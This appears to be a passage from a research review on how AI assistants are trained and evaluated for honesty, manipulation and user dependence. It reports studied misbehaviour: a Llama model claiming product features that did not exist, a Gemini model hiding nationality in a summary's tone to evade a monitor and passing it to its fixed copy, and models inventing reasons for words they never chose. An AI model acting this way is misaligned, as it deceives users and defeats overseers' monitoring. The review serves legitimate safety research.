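| Note in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

When trained only on user suggestions, the model learned to credit either the user or nothing, and became worse at reporting tool outputs. Broader training carried over to two of the three new kinds, though less well when Zhou and colleagues reworded them. It also helped with longer passages from another benchmark and with prompts containing two conflicting sources. But it did almost nothing for notes in the system prompt, where an application can put its memories of a user.

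The final line, which the user reads, is also the part that has to be trained. When Zhou and colleagues instead taught Qwen3 8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final line. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. They inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" in a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report, and checked whether the answer changed. Supervised fine-tuning taught models to predict which insertions had changed their answers, but not to mention those insertions when explaining their answers.

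Reinforcement learning closed much of that gap. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a kind of task the model had not trained on. The ability to report the influence of random words carried over to opinions voiced by the user only weakly, and in only one of the two models.

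Both methods score single replies, but the labels come from running the model again and can't be worked out by reading. They apply only to that model, because a hint that changes one model's answer may not change another's. An experimenter could also remove a message from five turns earlier and run the model again. However, Zhou and colleagues tested questions with one short answer, and the model gave its report in the same reply as the answer. It is still unknown whether a trained model could explain why it had suggested a hotel several turns earlier.

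### Explanations after a mistake

Without such training, a model may give a humble explanation that doesn't show how reliable the model is. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which came from a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer. At the end of 603 of these sessions, Lee revealed who wrote each answer and asked the model what had led it to its choices.

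Models blamed the texts or the set-up in only 4 of the 603 explanations. This suggests that they rarely deny their mistakes, but the total includes sessions in which the model had matched everyone correctly and had nothing to deny. Lee also never gave a false correction, so the test can't distinguish honest admission from a habit of accepting any correction.

DeepSeek V4 sounded the most self-critical. It mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. When the models saw the texts without any context, it also had the highest average confidence, 88%, and the lowest accuracy, 23%, which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right and mentioned stereotyping in 18 of 96 explanations. A rater who rewards explanations for sounding candid would have rewarded DeepSeek's most. The study used only three texts and counted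 word patterns, so it doesn't show how common this mismatch between sounding candid and being accurate is. Stereotyping may have caused DeepSeek's errors, but Lee did not change the texts to find out.

### Asking whether a reply was intended

Models have some access to what they were about to say. As a model reads a transcript, it computes activations for every earlier word, and some of these reflect the reply it was preparing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models use these activations. Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, inserted a random word such as "bread" as its reply, and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. The models usually said it was an accident.

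Lindsey then repeated the test after adding a pattern that represents bread to the model's activations from before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the reply, or an unrelated concept before it, had no such effect. The model was therefore drawing on traces of its earlier state rather than only judging whether "bread" fitted the conversation. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, then the most capable Claude models, but Lindsey describes such introspection as highly unreliable.

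G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone else had written that opening. It often detected that someone had. When they replaced its stored activations for the question with those for "Describe haggis", it almost stopped detecting the insertion. The opposite swap could make it deny writing an answer it had chosen itself. Both swaps worked even after the answer was complete, so the model was comparing the answer with those activations when asked, not recalling an earlier judgment.

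These experiments provide a real basis for honesty about intentions, but they concern a single word or topic. They also show how a model can sincerely give a false account, including an invented reason. The activations exist only while the transcript is in the input, so they can't help in a new session.

### Remembering earlier sessions

The false-memory tests in *OP-Bench* use 200 questions to measure how well models resist confirming something that never happened. A score of 100 means complete resistance. Without any memory, GPT-4o mini scored 68, Qwen3 32B 37 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26. With any of four memory systems, all three scored between 14 and 27, and adding memory made every model more likely to confirm something that had never been stored.

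One likely reason is that the systems almost always return something. In other tests in the same benchmark, they retrieved entries even for questions unrelated to anything stored. A loosely related entry could make a false memory look confirmed. The scores are only indirect evidence of how current models describe their earlier advice, because the models tested are older and mostly small, and the questions are more about the user's past than the model's own statements.

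Per-response feedback could address part of this if the rater sees the reply and the stored notes, and rewards the model for admitting it has no record. But the rater must also distinguish "I have no record of that" from "I never said that". If the model once told Ana to phone her brother, but its only note is that she prefers some distance from him, the first answer is true and the second is false. A rater who has only the note can see that the second answer is unsupported, but needs the original session to know that it is false.

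## Does rewarding later outcomes prevent manipulation or encourage it?

A rater who has every transcript can catch a false report of earlier advice, but still doesn't know how the advice turned out. A developer could wait and reward the outcome instead. This would fix ratings that people give before they discover a mistake. It would also reward anything else that raises the later score, including changes in what the user believes, wants or has got used to.

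### What counts as manipulation

Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influence by means that bypass a person's rational agency. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and identifies four recurring elements.

- Incentive: influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system acts as if it were planning for its effect on the person, so the influence is systematic and not an accident. This implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.
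- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

A single reply rarely contains evidence of incentive, intent, covertness or harm. An incentive is a property of the training set-up, so evaluators can't observe it in a transcript. An experimenter can test for intent by changing how the user reacts and checking whether the system switches tactics to keep its influence, but this takes several turns or conversations. Covertness depends on what the user understood, and asking users about it may give them the idea. Harm usually appears later, and measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

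Researchers disagree about which elements are essential to manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness probably is, because they consider influence that a person knows about to be persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. A person can manipulate without lying, for example by describing real crashes to keep a friend off a plane.

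Manipulation does not always take weeks. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The paper describes work by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. A change of belief does not by itself show manipulation, because good evidence changes beliefs too. In those experiments, the researchers knew the hidden objective because they had set it.

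Incentive is the most useful of the four for training because the developer controls it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a large share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

### Feedback after the outcome

When a user rates advice at the end of a conversation, the rating is partly a forecast of how things will turn out. The model can raise it by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the second option by showing the rater an outcome first, which is called hindsight feedback. The method simulates the outcome, so nobody has to suffer the consequences of bad advice.

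Their theory compares two averages of the user's utility, *U*, over possible states of the world:

- foresight value = the average of *U* under what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight value = the average of *U* under a separate model of the world.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant says it does, which makes the shopper 90% sure, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the television doesn't have 8K, the hindsight value is −1. The assistant's claim raised the foresight value but can't affect the hindsight value, as long as the world model isn't given the conversation. The world model may be inaccurate, but the assistant gains nothing by adding to its errors.

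Waiting longer makes the feedback more accurate. If the rater sees *N* steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(*N*+1) · (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount for later rewards and *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible reward per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the most a policy can earn in total is 10. The possible error is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

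Liang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the assistant could see. The shopper asked questions, bought one product or none, and rated the assistant either at once or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. True utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

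When Llama 2 7B was trained with PPO on immediate ratings, it learned to claim features that the products lacked. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, given after a 70-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, the average rating was 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, true utility was still 0.12.

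They then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so more ratings of that kind would not have helped a developer choose between them. The shopping training also had a modest effect on one set of hallucination tests, where average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

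The study used ten scenarios with pre-written replies, and people who didn't buy anything got no further information. This check could therefore miss an assistant that talked people out of good purchases, much as the booking model in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to discourage trips. The outcome was also unusually easy to judge, because it was a fact about a product, known within minutes, and the requirement existed before the conversation began.

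### When the user's judgement changes

The theory behind hindsight feedback assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed, but an assistant can change them. Suppose a shopper asks for an 8K television and the assistant convinces them that nobody needs 8K. The shopper may then be delighted with a television that isn't 8K, and would give the same rating in hindsight whether the assistant taught them something true about televisions or covered up a bad recommendation.

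Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build this possibility into the mathematics. They write θ for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action by the system can change θ, and the same event can earn a different reward under each θ. If each moment counts as the person judges it at the time, the total over *H* steps is the sum of

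*R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁),

where θₜ is the person's state at step *t*, and the other terms are the situation, the system's action and the next situation.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later exposure scores +100. The total is 0 over two steps and 100 over three. A system with a horizon of three or more steps therefore does best by converting Bob, although he would originally have objected.

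A more general theorem covers cases with two versions of a person and no way back from the second. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best available without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon, because the recurring gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss. For example, a change that loses 10 points and adds half a point to every later turn recovers the loss after 20 turns.

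A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it leaves less time to benefit from influence that lowers reward at first. But it is not always safer, because it also hides delayed harm. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust over the following weeks. A longer horizon may prevent this, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring one.

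Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early wishes, or pursues them until the person is miserable |
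| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any influence on θ forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
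| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

The initial-reward objective judges outcomes by the person's original wishes, but this doesn't remove the incentive to change the person. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even at the cost of his happiness. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because only his original wishes count.

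The last objective avoids harming any version of the person. A policy is acceptable only if every version finds it at least as good as having no system. Among acceptable policies, the objective selects one that can't be replaced by another that is better for some versions and worse for none. But the original Bob and the converted Bob disagree about conspiracy theories, so the only acceptable policy is to leave him alone.

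A formula containing only rewards and changes of state can't distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with exercise that Bob dreads at first and later loves, the numbers could stay the same, but most people would approve of the influence. An objective that permits the exercise because of those numbers must also permit the conspiracy theories, and one that forbids both is too restrictive to be of much use to a teacher or a therapist.

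These small constructed examples show that each objective can fail. They don't show how often it would fail with real users, and they don't rule out a better objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, without any agreed theory of how to do it. But a developer who asked users how they felt about a model's advice after a few months would be using something close to the final-reward objective. If Ana has come to see her brother as a burden, she may give a very high rating to the advice that kept them apart.

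### Engagement as a reward

Whether users come back is one of the easiest later outcomes for a company to measure. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early attempt to increase user retention. The researchers trained three small reward models from GPT-2. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, one whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another attempt, and one whether both would happen. Each reward model served its own group of new users for 30 days, and a fourth group used a chatbot without one. The chatbots with reward models lost users more slowly.

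The labels concerned single replies, yet rewarding them changed what people did weeks later. So a developer can affect users' behaviour over a month without training on month-long conversations. But retention, like time on site, doesn't distinguish a user who returns because last week's advice worked from one who returns because the chatbot gives them a reason to stay whenever they say goodbye.

Rewarding engagement works like the Bob example. A lonely user who becomes attached to a chatbot will send more messages, so rewarding messages also rewards attachment. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems, which can't addict anyone in one step but could gradually shift a user over many.

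One proposal is to ask people in advance how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and to ask afterwards whether they approve of any change. If someone planned on three hours a week and spent twenty, that would count against the system, even if each session had pleased them. This method relies on the user's standard instead of the company's. But the company earns more when people exceed their plans, so it has a reason not to ask.

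### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues that adds an overseer's forecast to the immediate reward, separates looking ahead from being rewarded for what happens. Training picks the action with the highest

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. No reward from a later step flows back to this one. A coaching reply can still score well, because the overseer expects it to help. A reply that makes the user easier to please next month gains nothing from next month's ratings.

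Farquhar and colleagues tested this on loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favourably than the identical finances of an English one. The monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the summary earned no reward for the later decision, and changing the nationality had no effect on the result.

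The protection disappeared when the overseer's approval came from outcomes. In one version, a fixed copy of the model made the decision after each summary, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to pass nationality to the fixed copy. This is a serious warning for methods that score a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation, and Farquhar and colleagues also apply it to Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback. They rank sources of approval by how little they depend on what the system achieves. They consider it safest for an overseer to predict whether the action would help the overseer finish the task alone, and least safe to play out the real consequences and score those, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

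The two methods deal with different faults. Hindsight catches a false claim about a television because the rater learns the truth. MONA removes the reward for preparing a user over several turns. It can't help with a false claim that fools the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't solve sycophancy, which takes only one reply. The overseer also has to be someone other than a pleased user, or the approval will have the same faults as a thumbs-up. MONA may also reduce performance, since training can't discover good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise, and its inventors did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

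### How short-horizon training acquires long-run influence

Training a learner to count only its immediate reward may not stop it from acting in ways that raise later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested simple learners in a game where cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary short-horizon learners almost never did.

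The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate had often cooperated in the round before too, so they scored higher and were copied more. In large populations, cooperation often became dominant, even though each learner's own training still gave no weight to later rewards.

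Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, led to cooperation even without selection. A learner that usually repeats its last action will mostly cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so it credits the current action for rewards that came from the previous one. In three of five runs, cooperation stayed at around 80–90%.

Cooperation was harmless in this game, but it represents any behavior that gives up reward now to change later conditions. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop made predictions of users' clicks more accurate, but also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, which matters because a service can raise its average score when the users it serves badly leave.

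Companies that build chat models also have an outer loop when they choose which version to keep. If a team tests several versions for a month and keeps the one with the best retention, it is selecting for effects over a month, whatever time horizon it used in training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about recommender systems that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. For a chat model, this could mean giving each user a different version in each session. Context swapping brought cooperation close to its normal level in most of the simple games, but it did not work in the news simulation. In the retention experiment on the 2023 chatbot, by contrast, each group of users stayed with one version for all 30 days.

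### Leaving changes in the user out of the reward

A developer can also keep the long horizon and remove only the reward that comes from changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

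Suppose a chatbot's reward is the usefulness of its reply plus twice the user's attachment to it. A plain reply scores 5 for usefulness and leaves attachment at 1, for a total of 7. A flattering reply scores only 4 for usefulness but raises attachment to 2, for a total of 8, so ordinary training favors it. If the plain reply is the default, the new method scores both replies with attachment at 1, which gives the flattering reply 6 and the plain one 7.

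Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method removes the chatbot's incentive to change the user's attachment, but the chatbot may still change it as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm. That is reasonable to hope for with political beliefs, which come under many influences at once, but less reasonable with a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot that is always available.

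The method also needs an estimate of how the user would have developed after the default reply. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate beyond a single step, so the developer has to rely on a causal model of the user. Someone must also decide which parts of a person count as delicate. If the club treasurer's skill at budgeting were included, the method would remove the reward for teaching him as well as the reward for flattering him.

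### Longer training on the same score

Training on whole conversations doesn't by itself reward what happens to the user. In the multi-turn experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the counsellor's reward climbed while its results on MindEval rose and then fell. The reward for each conversation was the average of the scores for the counsellor's replies, and didn't depend on the patient's later condition. The result is strong evidence that longer conversations don't fix a faulty score, but the experiment didn't test a reward based on a real later outcome.

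Correcting the known faults of the reward model didn't stop the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons that marked the discovered habits as worse to the original 30,000 or so, and repeated the single-reply training from the start. MindEval results again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits the model exploited were new. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, 78.5% and 78.6%, so that test did not reveal the problem.

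Penalties written during training also kept MindEval results high in the multi-turn version. But if a patient slowly changes her opinion of her family, the transcripts may contain no pattern that a penalty could target.

### Which outcomes are safer to reward

The safest later outcomes to reward are facts that the model can't alter by changing the user's mind, such as whether a booking exists or whether a product meets a requirement the user wrote down beforehand. The information has to come from a source other than the model, such as the airline's records. The horizon should be only long enough for the fact to emerge, because a longer one gives the model more opportunities to influence the user.

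A written requirement can go out of date, as Derek's ambition did, so users must be able to revise it. A revision made after talking to the model is weaker evidence than one made after trying the product or asking someone else. When the aim is to change the user, as in teaching, the user should choose that aim at the start, and a test taken without the model's help should measure the result.

Users' later opinions are riskier to reward. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that regret is more informative than satisfaction, but a model can avoid a penalty for regret if it can keep users from discovering what it did wrong. Return visits, time spent and attachment are the worst outcomes to reward, because a model can increase all of them by making users need it more.

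Even a good outcome measure becomes less trustworthy once training depends on it. MindEval could reveal the counsellor's decline because it was not part of the reward. If a developer trained fifty counsellors and released the one with the best MindEval result, that selection would be an outer loop, and the developer would need another independent measure to check the chosen counsellor.

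## Can training prevent dependence that builds over weeks?

Developers can train a model to avoid replies that seem likely to make people dependent. But dependence appears weeks later in the user's life, not in a transcript, so the training relies on proxies, and how well it works depends on whether they predict what happens to users. Trials of three and four weeks give fairly good evidence that a model's manner affects how attached people become to it. The evidence on how models affect users' decisions and skills comes mostly from single sessions. None of these trials compares a model trained under today's rules on reliance with one trained without them.

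### Comfort, decisions and skills

A person is emotionally dependent on a model when they need it to feel calm or cared for and suffer without it. Researchers usually measure this with questionnaires, for example by asking how sad people feel when a conversation ends. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for it in 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, two apps for talking to artificial companions. They counted signs of overreliance, such as leaving important judgements to the AI, and looked separately for harm. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but harm was visible in only 10.5%, though some may have happened outside the chats. The histories are also of little use for studying gradual change, because half of the users with usable timestamps had histories covering a few hours at most.

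People hand over decisions when they let the model settle matters they would want to judge for themselves. Ana does this if she gets the model's approval for every text she sends her family. Whether people accept bad advice is a better measure than how often they follow advice, since following good advice is sensible. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study that included such a test. After five days of conversations, participants had to provide unusual uses for a household item. The researchers tested whether participants would accept impossible suggestions from the AI even when they believed that part of their bonus depended on plausible uses.

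To measure loss of skill, researchers have to test users without the model and compare them with similar people who never had its help. Usage records can't replace that test. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these records contain tasks, interactions and outputs, but don't show whether users get better at doing the tasks alone.

A less dependent user can spend more hours with the model. If the club treasurer asks the model to coach him, he may spend an hour on each budget, whereas pasting in his receipts and taking the finished budget would need two minutes. And if heavy users are lonelier than light users, the model may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use it more.

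### A month with a warmer model

To tell these apart, researchers have to assign people to different models at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions, ranging from cold and formal to eager for a relationship, by adding a pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences of their own, and acted as if invested in the user. The researchers also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could see earlier chats.

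People who used a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended than people who used a cold one (6.0 points more on a 100-point scale). They also relied on it slightly more (2.7 points) and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (5.8 points). People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Four weeks of using a warm version rather than a cold one made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety and general well-being, or to loneliness and social connection.

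Kirk and colleagues treat growing sadness at parting from the AI, combined with falling enjoyment, as a sign that dependency may be forming. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. When the warm version was combined with personal conversations, it was one more for every 11. The first result is only just statistically significant by the conventional threshold, and a pattern in people's ratings is not enough to diagnose dependency.

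A moderately warm version of Llama produced the most attachment, and the warmest one seems to have put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from unaltered Llama to that moderate level of warmth.

The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found no comparable effect, but it tested different variables. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They were assigned personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but their heavier use could have been either a cause or a result of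 this.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with MIT, described differences between voice and text and between kinds of conversation. The randomised comparisons found no significant effects, so those differences are weak evidence. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month makes people lonelier than not using it.

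In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured how people felt about the rest of their social life, which is closer to a measure of harm. They assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Relative to the neutral group, the time they spent with other people barely changed, but their preference for asking friends and family for advice over asking the AI was 0.37 points weaker.

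Ibrahim and colleagues registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. They also chose topics on which flattery could do damage, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so letting users pick a style would not protect most of them.

### Acting on advice

One conversation can change what people do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal information about the user raised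 the personal-problem group's figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. At the follow-up, the two groups did not differ in well-being.

Following sound advice isn't a problem, and the researchers had filtered out potentially harmful replies. Luettgau and colleagues are more concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, which suggests they were no more careful when more was at stake. But the figures come from people's own reports after a single conversation, so they don't show whether people develop a habit of deferring over weeks.

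Akbulut and colleagues come a little closer to that with a study in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a model every day for five days. One group's model had a memory of earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a survey, and the third's had neither. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that access to earlier chats mostly made no difference, so switching off memory looks like a weak defence against attachment. However, everyone in the five-day study talked to an AI, so its evidence on exposure comes from comparing earlier days with later ones, not from a randomised comparison with people who had no exposure.

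### Working without the model

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Some participants could use GPT-5 while they worked on fraction problems or reading questions, and the others worked without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone did three more problems. Each session lasted about 15 minutes. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

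| Task | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass that check by copying its answers. The second experiment used a pretest without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap was still significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

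Two explanations fit these results, and they have different consequences over weeks. The first is that people with the assistant got less practice, which they would have to make up later. The second is that unaided work may have felt slow after instant answers, a feeling that might be gone by the next morning. The experiments can't separate the two because everyone took the test immediately.

In the second experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues that gives better evidence because it compared versions of the assistant. Practising maths with GPT-4 lowered high-school students' later performance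 without it, and a version that guided them as a tutor partly avoided this.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them had an AI assistant. The assisted group did not work significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations) on a 27-point quiz afterwards. They had failed to gain a new skill rather than lost an existing one. Assisted programmers who asked for explanations or concepts scored much higher than those who let the assistant do the work, but each pattern of use included only two to seven people, and they chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

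Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies show why a longer version would be difficult. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, after stricter instructions. The researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings, which is practical for an hour but hardly for a month. Fan's proposal partly avoids this problem because everyone could keep using AI. It would randomly vary whether the model gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation, and, with users' consent, link their usage records to tests they take alone.

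### What developers train instead

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both contain rules on reliance. To train a model on such a rule, a developer needs examples of replies that follow it and a way to score replies that don't.

Suppose a user writes late at night that the model is the only one who understands him. A clinician might write an example reply that takes his loneliness seriously, helps with whatever upset him, and asks whether there is anyone he used to talk to. Supervised fine-tuning on such examples makes similar replies more likely. A grader, typically a language model with written instructions, can also read the model's own replies and flag any that encourage exclusive attachment, such as "You don't need anyone else". Flagged replies get a lower reward, so reinforcement learning makes them rarer. In the study by Lu and colleagues, Qwen promised to stay with an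 isolated user forever, and a grader should catch that.

Kirk and colleagues' trial is the best evidence that such replies matter, because changing how the model wrote changed how attached people became. But the researchers altered many features together, from humour to claims of lived experience, so we can't tell from the trial which ones a grader should flag. Attachment also peaked at moderate warmth, so a grader that catches only blatant appeals might remove replies that put people off anyway and leave a model close to the version people became most attached to.

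The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues supports training against sycophancy to protect users' relationships, but its neutral version was stricter than most products would be, because a second model call removed validating language from its replies. The tutoring result supports protecting students' skills by rewarding guidance over answers. Less evidence supports advising users to stay in touch with other people, which both companies' rules favour in some form. None of these trials varied whether the model gave that advice, and a lonely user may agree with it without acting on it.

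A grader that sees one reply at a time will also miss dependence that builds up from harmless replies, such as a few comforting words every night. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in only 9.8% of users' messages, scattered among ordinary talk. Openly available language models could detect 12 of 14 such behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, so a developer could use them to search a whole history for recurring signs. But penalising every sign would be a mistake, because at least 60 of the roughly 72 histories that contained one showed no visible harm.

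### Why not train on the outcome?

A developer could follow users for a month, measure their dependence and use the result as the reward. The first obstacle is the size of the effects. Suppose two versions of a model differ by 0.1 standard deviations on a dependence questionnaire, half the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction. The number of people needed for each version is

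*n* = 2(1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

Here 1.960 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions don't differ, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference when they do. The test therefore needs about 3,140 people and a month to compare two versions once. Measuring everyone beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first reduces it to about 800 per version. Testing several outcomes increases the number needed, since each adds a chance of a false alarm. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30, with at least 90% power and a correction for multiple tests.

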